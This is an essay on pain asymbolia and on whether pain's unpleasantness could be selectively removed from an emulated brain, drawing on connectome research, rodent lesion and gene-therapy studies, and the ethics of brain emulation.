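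These patients also ignore other signs of danger. Bain describes one who was almost run over because he recognised the sound of a lorry's horn but did not react to it. Others put their fingers in flames or did nothing when an examiner approached with a knife. An inability to find pain unpleasant is not enough to explain this behaviour, because people who have never been able to feel pain can still try to avoid injury.

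Grahek suggested that the damage might also stop sights and sounds from acquiring emotional significance. Bain objects that this would not explain why patients ignored spoken warnings. Aphasia could stop patients from understanding a warning, but it is unlikely to explain every case. Five of Berthier's six patients ignored verbal threats, and only four had damage on the left side of the brain, where most people process language, so at least one of the two patients with damage on the right must have ignored a threat.

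Grahek could also reply that two separate problems often occur together because the brain areas involved are close. A stroke might damage both an area needed for unpleasantness and one needed for responding to threats. To test this, researchers would need a patient who does not mind pain but still ducks when someone throws a punch. One of Berthier's patients responded to visual threats, and another patient might respond more completely.

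Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that patients have lost a general capacity to care whether their bodies are damaged. In his theory, pain is a command to protect part of the body. Asymbolic patients still receive the command but do not treat it as binding, much as a passer-by might ignore a police officer's order to someone else. This explains their responses to the lorry and the flames as well as to the pinpricks. It might also explain why damage to one side of the brain affected the whole body, because a person who stopped caring about injury would stop caring about it on both sides.

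But if the pain is still unpleasant, as Bain understands Klein to say, it is unclear why the patients don't grimace or complain. Most people want an unpleasant experience to stop even when it doesn't threaten the body. Someone who didn't care about their hearing would still cover their ears to block out a horrible noise. Klein may have an answer. Griffith and Kind describe him as treating suffering as a further reaction to the command, and patients who lacked that reaction would have no reason to complain. But this would bring his account closer to Bain's, in which the patient does not suffer.

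Klein also compares asymbolia with depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves or their experiences. Klein and Duval quote a patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet who described "a pain that did not reach the soul". *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* likewise describes asymbolia as detachment from pain. If the conditions are related, researchers could study many more people than the 30 or so with reported asymbolia. However, descriptions of depersonalisation usually emphasise that patients react normally but complain that they feel little, whereas Berthier's patients reacted abnormally to pain and did not seem troubled by the change.

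Bain combines the two accounts. In his theory, an unpleasant pain represents part of the body as damaged or in danger, and also represents that damage as bad. Someone who does not care about their body can feel the damage without feeling that it is bad, so the pain is not unpleasant and gives them no reason to pull away. Bain compares this with two people who see a rock falling towards a vase. Both see the danger, but only the one who cares about the vase is afraid.

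This account explains more of what the case reports describe than either of the others does, including the lack of grimacing and the failure to react to threats. It still has trouble with Schilder and Stengel's first patient, who drank when she was thirsty and so had not lost every kind of concern for her body. Bain suggests that people may have one kind of care that protects the body from damage and another that meets its needs, and that asymbolia removes only the first. This is possible, but without separate evidence for the two kinds of care, it mainly restates which behaviours the patient lost. Bain would find it harder to explain a patient who did not mind pain but still cared about her body in other ways, for example by asking for treatment for an infected wound.

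### Whether what remains is still pain

Griffith and Kind reject the shared assumption that asymbolic patients feel pain. They point out that some patients denied feeling it and that language problems make many reports unreliable. They also suspect that asymbolia is a symptom of several conditions instead of a single disorder, just as a person may be unable to speak because of brain damage or because surgeons have removed the larynx.

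Griffith and Kind also argue that Grahek contradicts himself. He holds that pain essentially has several parts, that asymbolia leaves only one of them, and that asymbolia is still pain. These claims cannot all be true if nothing counts as pain without all the parts. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that the claims are compatible if pain only typically has those parts. Humans typically have kidneys, but someone on dialysis who has lost both is still human. This resolves the contradiction but does not show that the patients feel pain. The evidence for that still depends on what they report and how well they understand the questions.

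Bain applies the term "asymbolia" only to patients who say they feel pain, and Duval and Klein likewise suggest that patients who never report pain may have a different condition. This usage reasonably separates people who do not mind pain from people who do not feel it, but it makes it true by definition that asymbolic patients report pain. The discovery is then that such patients exist, and the evidence for it comes from the smaller group who report pain clearly and have no serious language problem.

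Under the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition, what these patients feel would not be called pain. Renaming it would not settle whether its intensity is normal, or whether a sensation matters morally if the person feeling it does not mind it. Bain accepts that the word "pain" could be reserved for the whole experience. On that view, the patients would be wrong to call their sensation pain, but it would resemble ordinary pain closely enough to explain why they do.

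## Whether unpleasantness alone could be removed from an emulated brain

In a detailed enough computer model of a brain, researchers could switch off only the cells they chose, observe the effect and switch them back on. Strokes and infections, by contrast, destroy whatever tissue they reach, and doctors cannot reverse the damage to see whether the patient starts to mind pain again. If the model could suffer, researchers might also have a duty to use this control to prevent its suffering.

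Whole-brain emulation aims to build a model of a particular brain that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

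A program can print "ouch" without containing anything that functions like the cingulate cortex or the amygdala. Researchers could remove the unpleasantness of pain only from a model that reproduces whatever makes pain unpleasant in a brain.

### How far emulation has come

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring and build a working model from both. Mapping has become much cheaper. The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But in 2025 complete maps still existed only for very small animals:

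| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex |

Recording neural activity is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no animal in which researchers have recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. The closest researchers have come is about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the zebrafish larva's brain.

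*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A wiring map isn't enough to run a brain, because it gives the number of contacts between two cells but not the strength of the signal, how learning changes it, or what a dose of a signalling chemical would do (*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026). A 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps with assumptions, such as the same firing threshold for every neuron. When researchers tested its predictions in living flies, some were right and others were wrong.

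In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walks to food, grooms itself and eats, but the brain model only selects among movements that the body's software can already perform. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that replacing the brain model with a few simple rules would produce much the same video. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists internal state, learning and hormonal changes as largely missing.

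Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers used a worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body, The Transmitter reports in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a model works like the animal's brain. For the same reason, an edited model might still be suffering even if it no longer struggles.

Flies have no cingulate cortex, so testing the theories about human pain would require an emulated mammal. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks optimistic, because a co-author of the 2025 report estimates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that just mapping a mouse brain's wiring would take about five years and $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts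 a human emulation a few decades away. For now, evidence about altering pain has to come from living animals and people.

### Sandberg's proposal

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat an emulated animal. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Sandberg thinks people should presume that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original had, and should treat the two alike. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, then pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too.

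In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there was no easy way to prove it. He therefore recommended a "better safe than sorry" strategy, which might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model.

Researchers might copy a brain cell by cell without understanding what most of the cells do. They could therefore build a brain that can suffer without knowing enough to bypass its pain centres, contrary to the argument in another article about Sandberg's proposal, on the news site MacSurfer. Sandberg's suggestion in the same article that virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones is more plausible, because software can keep a simulated drug away from cells where it would have unwanted effects.

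Neither of Sandberg's measures singles out unpleasantness. Real painkillers often reduce intensity too, and a model without pain systems would lose both dimensions along with nociception. Researchers could also avoid sending harmful signals from the virtual body. But a brain can produce pain without such signals, as it does in some paraplegic patients, and an emulation with a missing or badly connected body might do the same.

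Removing only the unpleasantness would be worthwhile where the rest of pain is useful. Researchers studying how the brain locates an injury need its signals to reach the brain. An emulated person might also want to know that something was wrong without suffering from it.

### What the narrower edit requires

The case for removing only unpleasantness depends on five premises:

1. Pain can lose its unpleasantness and keep its intensity.
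2. Unpleasantness depends on parts of the brain that researchers can identify.
3. Researchers can alter those parts without damaging much else.
4. They can check that the edit worked.
5. The pain that remains is not bad for the emulation.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Someone who thinks each one is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵).

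Removing unpleasantness alone requires only a single dissociation, in which pain intensity persists without unpleasantness. Rainville's hypnosis ratings and the patients with pain asymbolia who clearly reported pain are therefore relevant even if the claims about the ACC and S1 are wrong. However, hypnosis only reduced unpleasantness, and eliminating it may be harder. In the successive-stage model, changing a pain's meaning leaves the unpleasantness that comes from its intensity. The edit would have to remove that too, which no suggestion or drug has clearly done.

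Identifying the right parts of the brain is harder still. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) attributes the suffering in persistent pain to a network of regions, and later brain scans also found pain-related activity spread across the brain. Roger still found pain unpleasant after losing nearly all of his insula, ACC and amygdala, perhaps because his brain had reorganised.

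Researchers could prevent such reorganisation in an emulation by fixing the strength of its connections, but then the emulation could no longer form lasting memories in the usual way. If they let the connections change, they would have to keep checking whether the unpleasantness had returned.

### Silencing a region

Researchers could try to remove unpleasantness by silencing a whole region, imitating a drug or suppressing a selected group of cells. Each edit needs different information about the brain:

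| Edit | What the emulation must reproduce | Closest animal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silence a region | The region and its connections | ACC lesions in rats and mice |
| Imitate a drug | Which cells have the drug's receptors, and what the receptors do | Opioids and gene therapy in rodents |
| Suppress a cell group | How individual cells respond to painful stimuli | Silencing amygdala cells in mice |

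The evidence for silencing the ACC begins with *The affective component of pain in rodents* (Johansen, Fields and Manning, 2001), which used conditioned place avoidance. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* explains the method. An animal feels pain in one of two distinctive compartments and later chooses freely between them. If it avoids the compartment where it felt pain, researchers infer that the pain was unpleasant. Johansen and colleagues injected formalin, an irritant, into a hind paw of each rat. Rats with ACC lesions reacted much as other rats did, but they avoided the compartment less.

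*Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* reports a similar test, in which rats that had surgery without a lesion reduced their time in the formalin compartment from 305 to 184 seconds. Rats with ACC lesions went from 316 to 365 seconds, which was not a significant change. The two groups' changes differed by about 170 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 304 if the reported errors are standard errors. The lesion probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

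Mice with inflamed paws gave a similar result in *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC* (2024). After researchers destroyed neurons in the ACC, the mice no longer avoided the compartment where they had been in pain, but they still pulled the paw away at about the same pressure.

A rat might also fail to avoid the compartment because it cannot remember where it was in pain. However, *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* reports that rats with ACC lesions still learned to avoid electric shocks, which means they could remember places. The shocks must also have remained unpleasant, so silencing the ACC may remove the unpleasantness of a lasting ache but not of a sudden pain.

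Two other experiments suggest that the ACC is a poor target for removing unpleasantness alone. In *Electroacupuncture Relieves Neuropathic Pain by Suppressing ACC Pyramidal Activity via mGluR5 Inhibition* (2026), silencing the ACC's main excitatory cells made mice with nerve injuries less sensitive to pressure and heat, so the effect wasn't limited to unpleasantness. Silencing the same cells did not reduce sensitivity in uninjured mice. An edit that seemed selective in a healthy emulation might therefore not be selective in one with chronic pain.

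The borders of the silenced area also matter. Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019), in *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, transplanted cells that inhibit their neighbours into the ACC of mice with nerve pain from chemotherapy. Such mice normally come to prefer a chamber where they have received the painkiller gabapentin. Mice with transplants at the front of the ACC did not, and the team concluded that their ongoing pain had gone. When the transplants also spread to the back of the ACC, the pain remained unpleasant, so silencing a larger part of the region may be less effective.

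### Imitating a drug

A virtual opioid would not work in most current models. Electron microscopy, the usual way of mapping wiring, reveals little about which receptors a cell has. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and the brain's own opioids change how neurons respond. The website for Zanichelli and colleagues' report does not list neuromodulation among the minimum requirements for an emulation, so a model could qualify without having any opioid receptors. If it could feel pain, it might suffer more than the original animal, because it would also lack the brain's own pain relief.

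Even if the emulation included opioid receptors, activating all of them would not remove unpleasantness alone. Opioids reduce both the intensity and the unpleasantness of pain, according to *Synapse-specific opioid modulation of thalamo-cortico-striatal circuits*. They also act at many sites. One is the lateral habenula, a small structure near the thalamus that signals unpleasant states. Waung, Maanum and colleagues (2022) found signs of pain relief in rats when opioids acted there, in *A diencephalic circuit in rats for opioid analgesia but not positive reinforcement*.

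Software could confine the drug to one region. The review *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes similar work in rats. Activating opioid receptors in the ACC did not change the rats' responses to touch, heat or pressure, but injured rats came to prefer the place where they received this treatment, which suggests that it relieved something unpleasant.

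Gregory Corder and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere have since imitated morphine's pain relief without giving the drug ("Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits", *Nature*, January 2026). According to Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026), the team imaged cells that track pain to learn how morphine eases it, and used an AI system to judge pain from the natural behaviour of mice. They then designed a gene therapy that works as an off switch for pain in the brain. Activating it gave lasting relief without affecting normal sensation or triggering reward pathways.

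A related patent application covers DNA sequences that control the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, on which morphine acts. The therapy therefore seems to target the cells that make the receptor and silence them directly. This would be easier to reproduce in an emulation than the full effects of morphine, because researchers would need to know which cells have the receptor but not everything the receptor does.

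It is less clear that the switch removes only unpleasantness. Penn Medicine compares it to a knob that turns down a radio's volume, but in Price's radio analogy, volume stands for intensity. Mice cannot rate intensity and unpleasantness separately, so those that showed relief but still responded normally to touch may have been less bothered by the pain or may have felt less of it.

### Suppressing a group of cells

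In an earlier experiment, described in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) selected individual cells by their activity. They fitted mice with miniature microscopes and watched neurons in the basolateral amygdala while pricking, heating or cooling a hind paw. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful stimuli.

In other mice, the team pricked a paw and used a genetic method to mark the cells that became active, so that a drug could later silence them. With the cells silent, the mice still pulled the paw away, but they attended to it less and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track with harmful cold at one end and harmful heat at the other, mice with silenced cells visited both ends more often and stayed longer. They were as anxious in a maze as before and still liked sugar water.

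This is the most precise of the three edits, but it may affect more than pain. Only about 6% of the active neurons, a quarter of the pain-responsive group, responded solely to painful stimuli. Many others in that group also responded to unpleasant stimuli such as a bad smell or a loud noise. Silencing the whole group might make those stimuli less unpleasant too. That would be welcome if the aim is to prevent suffering, but it would interfere with research on anything except pain.

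Silencing the wrong cells could make pain more unpleasant. The review *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* describes an experiment in animals with nerve pain, in which activating the cells that run from the basolateral amygdala to the ACC made the pain less aversive and inhibiting them made it more aversive. An edit that silenced the whole amygdala would silence these cells too.

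The rodent experiments also share a weakness in how they measure sensation. Researchers usually infer that sensation is normal because the animal pulls its paw away at the usual pressure or temperature, but the spinal cord can produce this reflex without the brain. An animal that felt no pain might also pull its paw away and then ignore the stimulus. Separating reflexes from avoidance, as these experiments do, is therefore not quite the same as separating intensity from unpleasantness.

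A better test would train mice to turn left after strong heat and right after slightly weaker heat, with food as the reward. If they still chose correctly after the edit but no longer avoided the heat, they would have kept information about its strength and lost the aversion.

### How researchers could check the edit

An emulation would make such tests much cleaner. Researchers could save its complete state and run it four times from the same moment:

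| | Harmless warmth | Painful heat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | A | B |
| With the edit | C | D |

If each letter stands for the number of escape attempts, the effect of the edit on the response to pain is:

(D − C) − (B − A)

If A is 2, B is 30, C is 1 and D is 4, the edit has reduced the response to painful heat by 25 attempts, from 28 (B − A) to 3 (D − C). Subtracting C accounts for changes that occur without pain, such as general sluggishness. Living participants cannot start each condition in the same state, and in the hypnosis scans the order of the conditions may have affected the results.

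Researchers could also record every modelled neuron and completely undo the edit. They would still have to repeat the comparison of edited and unedited runs from many starting points, because a small change can make two runs diverge for reasons unrelated to pain.

But none of this measures how unpleasant the pain feels. In place-preference tests, Juarez-Salinas and colleagues took the loss of a preference for gabapentin as a sign that the pain had gone. The review of opioid receptors describes other experiments in which blocking those receptors at the front of the ACC also stopped rats from preferring a place linked to pain relief, but there the conclusion was that relief was no longer rewarding. An animal that shows no preference might therefore have no pain to relieve, or it might still be suffering. An edit to an emulated brain could pass this test by stopping relief from being rewarding,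 even if the pain remained unpleasant.

Full recordings do not solve the problem either. Researchers could train a model to predict avoidance from the activity of an unedited emulation and then apply the model to an edited one. If the model relied on cells that the edit silenced, the predicted avoidance would fall even if other cells had taken over their role.

An emulated person could rate their pain before and after the edit. If their intensity rating for the same heat stayed at 60 while their unpleasantness rating fell from 70 to 0, that would be stronger evidence that the two can be separated than any hypnosis experiment has produced. The person might still feel the unpleasantness but be unable to report it, so researchers would also have to look at facial expressions, choices and later memories.

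An emulation's answers about its pain would not prove that it felt anything. An accurate copy of a brain should give the same ratings as the original whether or not it has experiences, because it reproduces the causes of what the person says. Sandberg, more cautiously, told Live Science that asking an emulated person about pain and consciousness would give us "philosophically relevant information".

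Sandberg's principle of analogy is to assume, without proof, that an emulated animal has the same feelings as the original. But an edited emulation no longer has the same brain as the original. Its closest living comparison would be a mouse with the same cells silenced, and researchers do not know whether that mouse suffers. The principle is therefore a good reason to be careful with unedited emulations, but it gives little support for concluding that an edited one does not suffer.

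### What the edit would cost

Animals learn what to avoid from the unpleasantness of pain. Johansen and Fields (2004), in *Glutamatergic activation of anterior cingulate cortex produces an aversive teaching signal*, found that stimulating the ACC can produce this learning. An edit that removed unpleasantness from an emulated brain might therefore also impair its ability to learn what to avoid. Corder's mice stayed in places that could burn or freeze them, and some patients with pain asymbolia put their fingers in flames.

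A virtual animal can survive losing the unpleasantness of pain better than a real one, because its programmers can repair its body or remove dangers from its world. It would still behave differently from a normal animal in any task where pain matters. An emulated person controlling a robot would face real damage and would need another reason to avoid it. A warning they understood might be enough, since people who have never felt pain can still try to avoid injury.

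The edit would also make the emulation less accurate. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely a model's behaviour matches the original's, and they want standard tests to measure it. An emulation edited not to mind pain would fail some of these tests by design. That may not matter in research on eyesight, but it would make the emulation unsuitable for testing painkillers, because researchers cannot show that a drug relieves unpleasantness in a model that has none.

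The conflict between preventing suffering and keeping an emulation useful for research is greatest for chronic pain. After a nerve injury, the pain-responsive cells in Corder's mice began to react much more strongly to light touch. Silencing these cells reduced the animals' distress, but it also stopped this heightened response, which researchers would want to study. The emulations most likely to suffer for a long time could therefore be the ones researchers have most reason to leave unedited.

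Developing the edit could cause suffering as well. Suppose researchers tested 500 possible edits from 20 starting points each, with one minute of painful heat per test. The emulation might be in pain for up to 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Some edits might make the pain worse. Deleting the copy afterwards would erase its memory of the pain but would not undo any suffering.

Researchers could reduce this risk by starting with brief, mild stimuli and stopping any run that produced signs of distress. They could also record the unedited runs once and reuse the recordings for every comparison. Corder's team had to prick each mouse to mark its cells. But identical copies of an emulation would have the same cells in the same places, so one painful run could identify the cells for all the copies.

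### Whether pain that is not minded can still be bad

Suppose an edit removes only the unpleasantness, so that the emulation feels intense pain that doesn't bother it. If pain is bad only because it is unpleasant, this pain is not bad in itself. Price's radio analogy supports this view, since loud music does not harm a listener's mood just by being loud. Reports of patients with pain asymbolia who smiled or laughed during painful tests also support it.

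Philosophers disagree about asymbolia, which makes the conclusion less secure. If asymbolic patients' pain is still unpleasant, as Bain takes Klein to say, an edit that reproduced asymbolia could leave an emulation suffering without any wish to escape. On Bain's account, it would not suffer. Its behaviour could not show whether it was suffering, because on both accounts it would not try to escape.

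Some people think a creature can be harmed without feeling bad. Losing all concern for one's body might be such a harm, even if the person never regrets it. An emulated person could try the edit for an hour and then reverse it, which patients who had brain surgery for pain could not do. The person should decide whether to use it again only after returning to normal, because the edit might change what they cared about. An emulated mouse could not make this choice, so researchers would have to weigh the loss of concern against the suffering they expected to prevent.

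An emulation that did not mind pain could still suffer in other ways. Silencing the amygdala cells left Corder's mice as anxious as before, and an emulated mouse with the same edit might still be hungry or afraid, or be confused by a body that did not respond properly. Sandberg warned that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Removing the unpleasantness of pain would meet only part of that duty.
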